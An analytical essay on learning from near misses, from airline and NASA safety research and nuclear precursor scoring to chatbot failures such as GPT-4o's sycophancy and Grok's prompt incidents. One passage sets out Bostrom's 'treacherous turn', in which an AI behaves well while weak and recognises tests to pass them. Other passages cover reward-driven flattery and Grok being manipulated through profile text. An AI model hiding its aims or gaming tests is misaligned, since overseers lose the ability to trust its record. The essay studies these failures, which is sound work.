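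*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested whether US airlines improved after near misses, using data from 1990 to 2007. It followed each airline over time with a statistical method that keeps lasting differences between airlines from distorting the result. Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They didn't improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

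Part of this improvement could be chance, since an airline that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even if it changes nothing. But chance can't easily explain why airlines also did better after other companies' accidents, or why they learned from frightening near misses and not from dull ones.

According to Georgetown University's summary, Madsen's explanation is that airlines learn from a near miss when it fits a category they already recognise and that has caused accidents before. More mundane near misses include faulty cockpit displays, false alarms, traffic jams on taxiways and crew members who fall ill, according to The Enterprise's *BYU study*. Some of these are harmless, but NASA would have put foam strikes on the same list in 2002.

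More data on small failures doesn't settle which ones matter. At four US airports with advanced ground radar, researchers counted how often in one month aircraft on the taxiways came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had 21 such moments and Memphis had 5, but Memphis had so much less traffic that its rate per encounter between aircraft was more than three times Atlanta's. No taxiing planes collided at either airport. Madsen and his colleagues ask whether figures like Atlanta's mean that an airport is heading for a collision or that its staff are good at moving planes close together. The count alone is consistent with either explanation, so someone has to investigate the airport to find out.

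### Collecting reports is not learning

Hospitals copied aviation's reporting systems around 2000 and have since gathered millions of reports, but there is little evidence that this has made patients safer. Carl Macrae, who wrote a book on how airlines learn from close calls, thinks they copied the wrong part. In *The problem with incident reporting*, he argues that healthcare spent 15 years building online forms, databases and categories when it needed people to investigate incidents and make changes.

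A nurse who can't find a drug borrows some from the next ward, and the patient gets it on time. If she also fills in a form, the hospital has a record of the missing drug, but the next ward may now be short of it. Even a hundred such forms won't help unless someone with time and authority investigates why the drug keeps running out. Similarly, a hospital with several types of infusion pump can collect excellent data on errors but keep using the same pumps if it files every report under "user error".

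The FAA expects US airlines to assess the risks identified by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and through a shared database, and its inspectors check that they did. Inspectors can put an airline that hasn't under closer surveillance, so airlines can't simply ignore a warning. This doesn't guarantee that every warning is acted on, since the FAA itself neglected the radar data around Reagan National.

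### The same shortages, but a different result

Vaughan compared NASA, which lost two shuttles, with air traffic control, which caught most of its mistakes early. Lack of money, the obvious excuse for not acting on small failures, doesn't explain the difference. Congress kept both agencies short of funds for decades, and both worked to tight schedules. To find out what made air traffic control so safe, Vaughan spent time in four New England facilities, listening in beside controllers as they worked.

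Much of the answer lies in how air traffic controllers and NASA handled small deviations. Vaughan told Columbia News in *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers* (2022) that trainee controllers work live traffic while a trainer listens in, until they automatically notice something odd in a pilot's voice. A controller who sees two planes drifting together corrects them in seconds. At NASA, engineers examined the damage after the flight, and their analysis then went through several levels of review, accumulating supporting evidence.

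Controllers also have much more power than Thiokol's engineers had. A controller with no room for another plane can answer "unable", and the neighbouring controller has to hold it. Controllers belong to a union, and in the 1990s the Clinton administration gave them a legal right to help design new equipment and procedures. At Thiokol, four managers overruled the company's engineers the night before *Challenger* flew.

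The controllers' say in design proved useful near Boston in 2004, when the FAA moved two radar facilities into one new building. The old control rooms were small and dark, and controllers sat close together so that they could overhear each other. The new room was much bigger and brighter. Supervisors sat inside a large ring of desks with only three exits and couldn't reach their controllers quickly. A group of managers, union representatives and controllers, who didn't get on at first, had the ring split into two smaller ones with four exits each. They also changed who worked which airspace, because controllers from the smaller facility were getting the same pay as the others before they could handle the harder traffic.

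The comparison is limited because Vaughan made it knowing how both stories had turned out, and because the jobs are very different. Airliners are standard machines, and controllers get thousands of chances a day to see whether their methods work. NASA had flown the shuttle, an experimental vehicle, only 24 times before it lost *Challenger*.

The Washington collision is a more serious problem. Vaughan admires controllers for asking "How can we make this work here?" when a national rule doesn't suit their airspace. The controllers at Reagan National did much the same when they relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid planes. People in Boston used that skill to rebuild the room, while those in Washington used it to cope with a helicopter route they had asked others to move. So improvising is a safe response to a shortage only if the people doing it can also get the underlying problem fixed.

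### Can an organisation be careful enough?

Before Vaughan, other researchers had asked how dangerous organisations stay safe. In the 1980s and 1990s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which had far fewer accidents than seemed likely for such dangerous work. They called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later listed five habits that such organisations share. People in them worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to the work itself, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most decide, whatever their rank.

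Charles Perrow argued that even with good habits, accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets parts affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw. Tight coupling lets one failure set off the next before anyone can step in, as when cars follow each other too closely in fog. Adding backups may only make the system harder to understand. The political scientist Scott Sagan agreed with Perrow after studying close calls with US nuclear weapons. He also doubted that organisations learn well from close calls, since the people involved often have reasons to hide them.

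Both camps can claim the same evidence. Decades without an accidental nuclear explosion could mean that the safeguards are strong or that everyone has been lucky. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticize both camps in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow's scheme puts aircraft among the most accident-prone systems and manufacturing among the least, yet airliners rarely crash, while oil refineries and chemical plants often have accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly by how often they failed.

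Leveson and colleagues make an equally good point against the other side. Engineers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping planes far apart, so that a controller has time to correct a mistake. It is therefore not an example of careful people keeping a tightly coupled system safe. The aircraft carriers in the research were on peacetime operations and could usually delay or divert a plane.

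The high-reliability habit of worrying about small failures helps most when there is time between the small failure and the disaster. There was almost no time over the Potomac, where a helicopter at its permitted altitude could be 75 feet below a jet. Moving the helicopters was a better remedy than any amount of attentiveness.

### Eight tests

Aviation adopted most of its safety practices over the same few decades, so nobody can say how much each contributed to safety. An organisation could also pass most of these tests and still have an accident, but an outsider can check the results, unlike a promise to take safety seriously.

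1. People can report their own mistakes to somebody who has no power to punish them, and they do. A team that reports no mistakes at all should worry its managers.
2. The people who analyse the reports don't answer to those responsible for the schedule or the budget, and they can publish criticism of the company and its regulator.
3. Somebody has the job of counting dangerous events, including those that nobody volunteers, and a written limit says how many are too many. The FAA had the radar data for Washington but no such limit.
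4. Reviewers compare each anomaly with the original standard, and not just with the last result they accepted. On the shuttle, this would have meant asking why hot gas was reaching the O-rings at all.
5. Repairs remove the cause. The team can explain why the failure happened, has tested the repair under realistic conditions, and has set a date for replacing any temporary fix.
6. The people closest to the danger can stop the work, and some of them have done so without harming their careers.
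7. Warnings reach everyone who faces the same hazard, including competitors. United's near miss didn't reach TWA, and Transocean's warnings from the North Sea apparently didn't reach its own crew in the Gulf of Mexico.
8. Related failures become rarer afterwards, according to a measure that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report. If only the number of reports has fallen, people may have become afraid to speak up.

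## How much can a run of fixed failures tell us about the risk of disaster?

When a pilot swerves just in time to avoid another plane, the airline learns that its planes can end up on a collision course and that its pilots can get out of one. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, argued that a near miss is evidence of both a danger and the ability to avert it, so people who agree on all the facts can still draw opposite lessons. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the industry could point out that very little radiation had escaped and nobody had died, while much of the public saw a serious accident.

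Flight crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights, according to studies cited in The Enterprise, yet almost all of those flights land safely. Like Atlanta's close calls on the taxiways, that figure could reflect danger, skill or both. A run of fixed failures is ambiguous in the same way, because it shows both that things went wrong and that people were able to fix them.

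### How people read a near miss

People tend to choose the comforting interpretation. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and avoided failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both considerably higher than the one whose mission failed.

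Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, everyone read the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. They also had students manage the daily operations of a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. The students could view damage estimates on screen and were paid according to their results. People who knew about earlier near misses tended to choose the riskier option.

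That could be sensible, because if you don't know how dangerous something is, surviving it is some evidence that it's safe. But Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. An engineer who felt this way could quote the correct risk at a meeting and still act as if it were smaller.

Expertise didn't protect people either. Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later studied both members of the public and professional risk experts, according to Newswise. Participants who had escaped flood damage by luck chose less flood insurance than the others, and some chose none. Those who had escaped a hurricane by luck were less willing to evacuate before the next one.

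The effect depends on what people notice about the near miss. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes near misses that make people feel resilient from those that make them feel vulnerable. A homeowner may prepare less for the next storm if the last one left the house untouched, but is more likely to prepare if it dropped a tree on the car. A burnt O-ring that still sealed the joint could easily seem like a sign of resilience.

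The evidence is mixed. In *The day after the disaster* (2022), Liang, Rakow and colleagues pooled seven experiments in which 841 students chose where to live on a simulated map. Each student made 400 choices and lost points if a disaster hit their house. When a disaster destroyed neighbours' houses but missed theirs, students became slightly more cautious, though much less so than when they lost their own. The danger was hard to overlook in this game because the screen showed the exact risks and marked every damaged house in black.

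The game also included two villages with the same risk for each house. In one, a disaster struck in 1 percent of rounds and hit 90 percent of the houses. In the other, disasters struck in 10 percent of rounds and hit 9 percent of the houses. The chance of losing a particular house in a given round was therefore

0.01 × 0.90 = 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.009.

The students were still more likely to move away after a large, rare disaster than after a small, common one. If an organisation's failures happen one at a time, it may be under less pressure to change than its total risk warrants.

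People may also behave differently in real life than in experiments. Dillon cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated, but the false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about the second. Managers can also influence how people interpret a near miss. According to Design World, people on uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010 were better at recognising near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency.

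### What 24 safe flights can show

Some of this can be settled with arithmetic. Suppose a shuttle has the same chance *p* of being lost on every flight, and the result of one flight doesn't affect the next. The chance that *n* flights in a row are safe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Before *Challenger*, NASA had flown 24 times without losing a shuttle. To see how high the risk could have been, find the value of *p* that would give such a record only a 5 percent chance:

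(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

At the usual 95 percent standard, then, the flight record couldn't rule out a loss rate as high as 11.7 percent, or more than one flight in nine. This is an upper limit, not a best guess. Dividing 3 by the number of safe flights gives a quick approximation of it, in this case 12.5 percent.

Feynman compared estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight, including 1 in 100 from engineers and 1 in 100,000 from managers. NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to show that the risk was below 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to show that it was below 1 in 100,000. The shuttle flew 135 times, and two of those flights ended with the loss of the shuttle.

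NASA did have other evidence, such as tests of individual parts and calculations of how they would behave. Engineers have to rely on this kind of evidence for any machine that is too new or too expensive to fly thousands of times. But it's only as reliable as their understanding of the machine. If they can't explain why a joint keeps burning, they can't use theory to make up for the missing flight data.

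The calculation also assumes that every flight is equally risky. *Challenger* took off in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle, so its crew faced a greater risk than the average over the previous flights. A good repair would make later flights safer than that average, so we again need to tell good repairs from bad ones.

### Twenty repairs and one related failure

Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a company's fixes remove causes or only symptoms. After each fix, the outsider checks whether the same failure comes back, and sometimes also looks for a related failure, a different one that the same cause could produce. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the method.

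| What the outsider finds | Chance if fixes remove causes | Chance if fixes remove symptoms | What it does to the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed failure stays away | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 to 1 in favour of causes |
| Twenty fixed failures all stay away | 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 | 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.12 | 2.9 to 1 in favour of causes |
| A search turns up a related failure | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 to 1 in favour of symptoms |
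| A search turns up nothing | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 to 1 in favour of causes |

After 20 successful repairs in a row, the outsider's confidence that the company removes the causes of failures has risen from 50 percent to only about 75 percent. A single related failure then cuts it to about 37 percent, and the company would need 30 more successful repairs to offset that failure.

The 20 repairs are weak evidence that the causes were fixed, because fixing only a symptom usually stops the visible failure too. If symptom fixes failed half the time, 20 successful repairs would favour fixed causes over fixed symptoms by more than 300,000 to 1. Searching for related failures is more informative because a symptom fix is less likely to pass that test. Two searches that find nothing multiply the odds by 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 3.2, slightly more than all 20 repairs do.

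Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the results are independent, meaning that no shared cause makes the repairs hold up or fail together. Suppose 20 families on the same street fit oversized fuses in June. All 20 repairs look fine until the first cold night, when everybody switches on a heater. Before then, the 20 repairs are closer to one observation than to 20, so the odds should change by a factor closer to 1.06 than to 2.9. Software repairs can share a weakness too, if the same team makes them all and checks them with the same test.

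The shuttle nozzle joint that never sealed in 1985 was a related failure. But Mulloy had a separate explanation for it, so it did little to reduce confidence in the field joints.

### Scoring a near miss by what was left

Counting near misses treats a serious one the same as a trivial one. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that aviation and nuclear power have looked for precursors, the events that might precede an accident, for longer than blood banks and hospitals have. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also scores them. It asks how likely damage to the reactor's core was, given everything that had already gone wrong:

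score = probability of core damage, given the event.

For example, suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling and has two backup pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if one pump is already out for maintenance, the chance of losing all cooling is 1 in 100. The remaining equipment will probably prevent an accident in both cases, but the second event scores a hundred times higher. The analysts also have to allow for shared weaknesses. If a mechanic has used the wrong grease on both pumps, multiplying their separate failure rates makes the plant look much safer than it is.

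Some faults don't trigger an emergency but leave a safety system unavailable for months. Analysts estimate how much such a fault added to the chance of core damage during that time. The NRC classes an event as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. People in the industry also use "near miss" more loosely. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* uses the term for a problem that raises the risk enough for the NRC to send an inspection team, but doesn't give a numerical threshold.

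One of the best-known examples is Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found a hole about the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the water, which exceeded 2,000 pounds per square inch during operation.

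For years, staff had cleaned boric acid off the plant's air coolers and replaced filters that had clogged with rust. These fixes treated the symptoms well enough to keep the plant running. In late 2001 the NRC had also let the owner postpone an inspection of the nozzles by several weeks.

The lining held and nobody was hurt, so an injury count would have missed the episode. The NRC scored it at about 6 in 1,000, taking into account other weaknesses in the plant's emergency cooling. On that scale, Davis-Besse was as serious as 6,000 events that barely qualified as precursors.

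The same plant had an earlier near miss in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the reactor had been running near full power. The operators took more than two hours to close off the leak, and part of the core melted. A good score for the 1977 event would have accounted for what might have happened at full power with a slower crew.

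Precursor scores depend on a model of the plant and on estimates of how often each part fails, so they can't include a route to disaster that nobody has thought of. Someone also has to recognise that an event is worth scoring, and clogged filters are easy to treat as a maintenance job. Modelling the system is harder for AI developers. Barkett and colleagues point out that AI failures are more diffuse than damage to an O-ring, and that people often can't tell a worrying anomaly from normal behaviour. To score an AI near miss, a developer would need to know how likely its remaining safeguards were to fail in the same situation.

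### When the system changes

A record is most useful if the system stays the same. The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 how little even an unchanged program's record can establish. Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about how reliable it is. Under a standard assumption that treats all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

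*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a 50 percent chance of getting through the next 1,000. Regulators have asked that flight-control software on airliners fail no more than about once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate that reliability by running the program and waiting.

Changing a program makes its record less relevant. Strictly speaking, 1,000 hours without a failure are evidence about the old version, and even a small repair can introduce a new fault. Engineers can reasonably keep some of their confidence if they change one line and can show that the change doesn't affect the rest of the program. They should keep much less if the change gives the software more power to do harm, as when Boeing let MCAS move the 737 MAX's tail further.

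AI developers replace whole models, often several times a year. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier successful deployments as "precedent rather than proof", and requiring evidence that each more capable generation is safe, without relying on how previous ones behaved. This may be slightly too strict, because a company that has trained five well-behaved models has probably learned something about how to train a sixth. But past behavior is least informative about the new model's extra abilities. If earlier models never broke into a computer network because they couldn't, their record is almost no evidence of how a model that can will behave.

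A further problem is that a capable AI system might behave differently when it detects a test, whereas an O-ring burns the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most worrying version of this the "treacherous turn". A system whose aims conflict with its developers' might behave well while it is weak, because bad behaviour would lead them to correct it or shut it down. Once it was too strong for them to stop, it would no longer have that reason. Before then, its safety record could improve as it became more capable, and people could mistake this for proof that more capable systems are safer.

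A calculation like the earlier one shows what this does to the evidence. Suppose a well-behaved system passes a certain kind of safety test 99 percent of the time, while a misaligned system that can't recognise the test passes only 50 percent of the time. Twenty passes in a row favour the well-behaved system by

(0.99 ÷ 0.50)²⁰ ≈ 860,000 to 1.

If the misaligned system learns to recognise the test and also passes it 99 percent of the time, the ratio for each test becomes 0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1. Then 20 passes, or even 20,000, give the developer no evidence about which system it has.

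Bostrom's scenario requires a lot to go wrong. The system would have to have aims that its developers hadn't noticed, work out when they were watching, and almost never slip up. Less capable systems would probably make mistakes when they tried to hide something, giving developers a chance to catch the problem early. The scenario is therefore weak evidence that any particular system is hiding its aims, but it shows why a clean record can't rule this out. A developer would learn more from tests that the system can't distinguish from ordinary use, or from examining how the system works internally.

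### The organisations nobody studied

Perrow's complaint that investigators leave out the systems that didn't fail applies to every lesson we might draw about fixed failures from this history of disasters. For example, *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, a 2025 study of how pilots respond when a colleague raises a safety concern, used transcripts only from flights that ended in an incident, so it couldn't show how often pilots respond in the same way on ordinary flights.

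Suppose that ten of 1,000 organisations have a disaster, and investigators find that nine of those ten had a long run of fixed failures beforehand. To judge whether such a run is a sign of higher risk, we also need to know how many of the other 990 organisations had one.

| | If 90% of the other 990 also had a run of fixed failures | If 10% of them did |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a run of fixed failures | 900, of which 9 had a disaster (1%) | 108, of which 9 had a disaster (8.3%) |
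| Organisations without one | 100, of which 1 had a disaster (1%) | 892, of which 1 had a disaster (0.1%) |

A run of fixed failures is a strong warning of disaster if few of the organisations that avoided disaster had also fixed a lot of failures, but it has little predictive value if most of them had. A book about the ten disasters can't show which is true, because it leaves those organisations out.

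The first possibility is probably closer to the truth, at least if any minor failure counts. Most large organisations fix things all the time, and flight crews make hazardous errors on most flights. It would be more useful to compare organisations that remove causes with those that don't, but researchers have much less data on this. Some studies do include organisations that stayed safe, such as Madsen and colleagues' study of 64 US airlines and the research on Heinrich's triangle covering more than 25,000 workplaces. But neither could show whether each repair had removed a cause.

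Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that an O-ring failed can pick out the memos about O-rings from thousands of documents about other parts. Before the failure, the engineers had to decide which of many problems deserved attention, and some alarming problems came to nothing. Barkett and colleagues accept that the full evidence of normalization appears only after a disaster, and that their case studies show how the process works but not how often it ends badly. They also concede that the public record of AI companies is consistent with both normalization and organisations learning under difficult conditions.

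Case studies can still disprove a general rule. NASA's experience shows that an organisation can fix one failure after another and still be heading for a disaster. It can't show that AI developers are likely to have one, or how many other organisations with similar habits will avoid one.

The correction argument also has a selection problem, because a list of the AI failures that people noticed and fixed leaves out every failure that nobody noticed. Two people can estimate how many are missing by searching separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws in a system, another finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws, so presumably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so about five are still missing.

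If only three flaws had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 3 = 100, with 68 still to find. The estimate works only if the reviewers search independently and all the flaws are about equally easy to spot. If some are hard for anyone to see, both reviewers will tend to miss the same ones, and the true number will be higher than the estimate.

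## What did AI developers change after chatbot failures since 2023?

A developer can fix a faulty chatbot in several ways. The quickest is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This takes minutes and leaves the model itself unchanged. The developer can also add a filter that blocks certain requests or replies, limit how people use the chatbot, or go back to the previous version if an update caused the trouble. Retraining changes the model itself but takes much longer. The developer can also change the release process, the tests and approvals that a new version must pass. This may catch the next fault, but it doesn't help people using the faulty version.

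Any of these changes can fix the cause or only the symptom, depending on what went wrong. If somebody wrote a bad instruction, deleting it removes the cause. But if the fault came from training, a new instruction may suppress the behavior without removing the tendency.

### Bing's five-turn limit

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71 percent of users' feedback on the AI answers was a thumbs-up. But in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* that users found the chatbot a bit moody.

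Microsoft thought there were two causes. Long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes mirrored the tone of the person writing to it. Two days after publishing this explanation, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new conversation.

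Limiting conversation length was a reasonable emergency measure against confusion, because the model has less to keep track of in a short conversation. It did much less to stop the model from mirroring a user's tone, since a user can be angry from the first message.

The limit also annoyed users, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Microsoft soon raised it to six turns, and Windows Central later reported increases to 10 and then 15. Microsoft also let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies, and in May it dropped the waiting list. It said it was still improving the model, but outsiders couldn't tell how much of the loosening was due to a better model and how much to impatient customers.

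### The update that users liked

OpenAI's trouble in April 2025 began in the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a model on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

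Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when the evidence doesn't support it. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal from user ratings, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated GPT-4o also encouraged users' anger and urged them to act impulsively.

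Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no release test for it. The model did well on the tests OpenAI did have, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

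The users' approval was weak evidence because the fault was pleasing users. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings in the trial, so the trial was likely to miss the distortion that the training had caused.

OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

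The programmer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin but compared the second to a good engineering report after a system failure (Willison, 2025). In the second explanation, OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates.

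These promises go further than withdrawing one bad version because they address the reasons OpenAI missed the fault. But they are hardest to keep when a popular model is ready and the only objection is a tester's hunch. The best evidence that they work would be a release that OpenAI delayed because of such a hunch.

### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X, so many of its mistakes are public. In February 2025, users asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation and found an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, and said xAI had removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out.

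In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It corrected the problem within hours. According to VentureBeat, it also promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI hadn't explained how the change had been possible.

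xAI's new checks addressed an underlying cause, because anyone who can secretly rewrite the prompt can produce many different failures. But an incident in February had already shown that one employee's change could reach every user, and xAI announced the checks only after a second incident.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. Its engineers searched for the harmful lines with ablations, experiments in which they remove part of a system to see whether the problem goes away. They identified instructions not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to be engaging. xAI removed the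 old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

This investigation was better than the earlier ones because the engineers tested their explanation. But they didn't explain why nobody had caught the old instructions before they went live. The checks xAI promised in May covered employees editing the prompt, but these instructions apparently got in through a change elsewhere in the code. xAI also left Grok running until about 3 p.m. on 8 July, at least three hours after noticing the bad replies that morning.

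Old code may not be the whole explanation. Czopek reports that over the previous weekend, xAI had told Grok "not [to] shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". If that instruction contributed, part of the cause was xAI's decision about what kind of chatbot it wanted, and removing old code wouldn't change that decision.

xAI had instructed Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered, even though Microsoft had warned about such mirroring on a public blog more than two years earlier.

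### Images and user profiles

By January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that xAI called this an "isolated" lapse. X then announced that it had blocked Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, DW reported. It also blocked users from generating such images where they are illegal.

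Nine Reuters journalists tested the new limits. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that Grok still sometimes made sexualized images, even after the journalists warned it that the people shown hadn't consented.

In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). New Mexico sued on 1 December. The state alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned that Grok was prone to making such material, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). No court has ruled on this claim, and the state's announcement doesn't give dates for the warnings.

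Grok had two smaller problems in August 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) describes how users made it post offensive messages by exploiting a loophole involving the profile text on X accounts. Later that month Grok gave nonsensical answers, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes to a technical glitch.

### Fast repairs and repeat failures

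| Episode | Warning before release | Time to fix | What the company changed | Did it publish a cause? | Related failure later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | None in Microsoft's account | About 10 days after launch | Length of conversations, later the choice of tone | Yes, two likely causes | Grok mirrored users' tone in 2025 |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Testers' unease | 3 days to a new prompt, 4 to the start of the withdrawal | Prompt, model version and release process | Yes, in detail | Less extreme flattery in later models |
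| Grok, February 2025 | None in xAI's account | As soon as users complained, according to xAI | Prompt | Partly: an employee's change | May 2025 |
| Grok, May 2025 | The February episode | Hours | Prompt, review and monitoring | Partly: not how the person bypassed review | July 2025 |
| Grok, July 2025 | The two earlier episodes | 16 hours until xAI took Grok offline | Code and prompt | Yes, but not why nobody caught it | August 2026, through users' profiles |
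| Grok images, January 2026 | Repeated warnings, New Mexico alleges | Reuters could still get such images in February | Filters and regional blocks | Only "lapses in safeguards" | The same failure, within weeks |

xAI made some of the fastest repairs and had the most repeat failures. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, because outsiders can see Grok's public posts but not most conversations with ChatGPT or Bing. Still, the speed was possible mainly because deleting a few lines of text is easy. It took longer to find out who could add such lines, and how.

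### Which failures were misalignment?

Only some of these cases provide much evidence about whether developers will catch and correct misalignment. In February and May 2025, Grok was following bad instructions that somebody at xAI had written, and it used them much as their author must have expected, so those two cases are evidence about xAI's control over its staff.

The cause of the July 2025 failure is less clear. xAI surely didn't want Grok to praise Hitler, and it described the model as ignoring its core values to be engaging. But the model was roughly following its instructions, so faulty instructions explain most of the failure. The sexualised images came from users' requests and the company's decisions about what to allow. In August 2026, outsiders manipulated the chatbot through a security hole.

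Bing's rude replies were a mild case of misalignment, since the model produced them without Microsoft asking for them. GPT-4o is the clearest case. OpenAI wanted a helpful model, but its training produced one that was too eager to please. OpenAI staff then made a separate mistake by releasing it.

So two cases directly support the correction argument, but in only one of them did the company remove the specific change that had made the behaviour worse. OpenAI had two advantages that it may not have next time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the flattery was obvious to many of them. The previous version was also good enough to go back to. Going back helps much less if every version has had the fault, or if nobody notices it until it has done lasting damage.

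### Has flattery become rarer?

Withdrawing the update removed the worst flattery. Several months later, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harmful behaviour remained, counting sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions. A separate AI model played a troubled or conspiracy-minded user in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT, and research assistants graded each reply. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as its successor, ChatGPT-5. In one conversation, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vaccines.

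ChatGPT-5 was an improvement, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn. The study was small, with 14 conversations for each version tested, and the graders agreed with each other only moderately. Kirgis and colleagues also found that a version of ChatGPT-5 offered to programmers showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones in August 2025, and that the ratio had reversed by October. An outsider who checked the repair in only one of those months would have misjudged the model's behaviour in the other.

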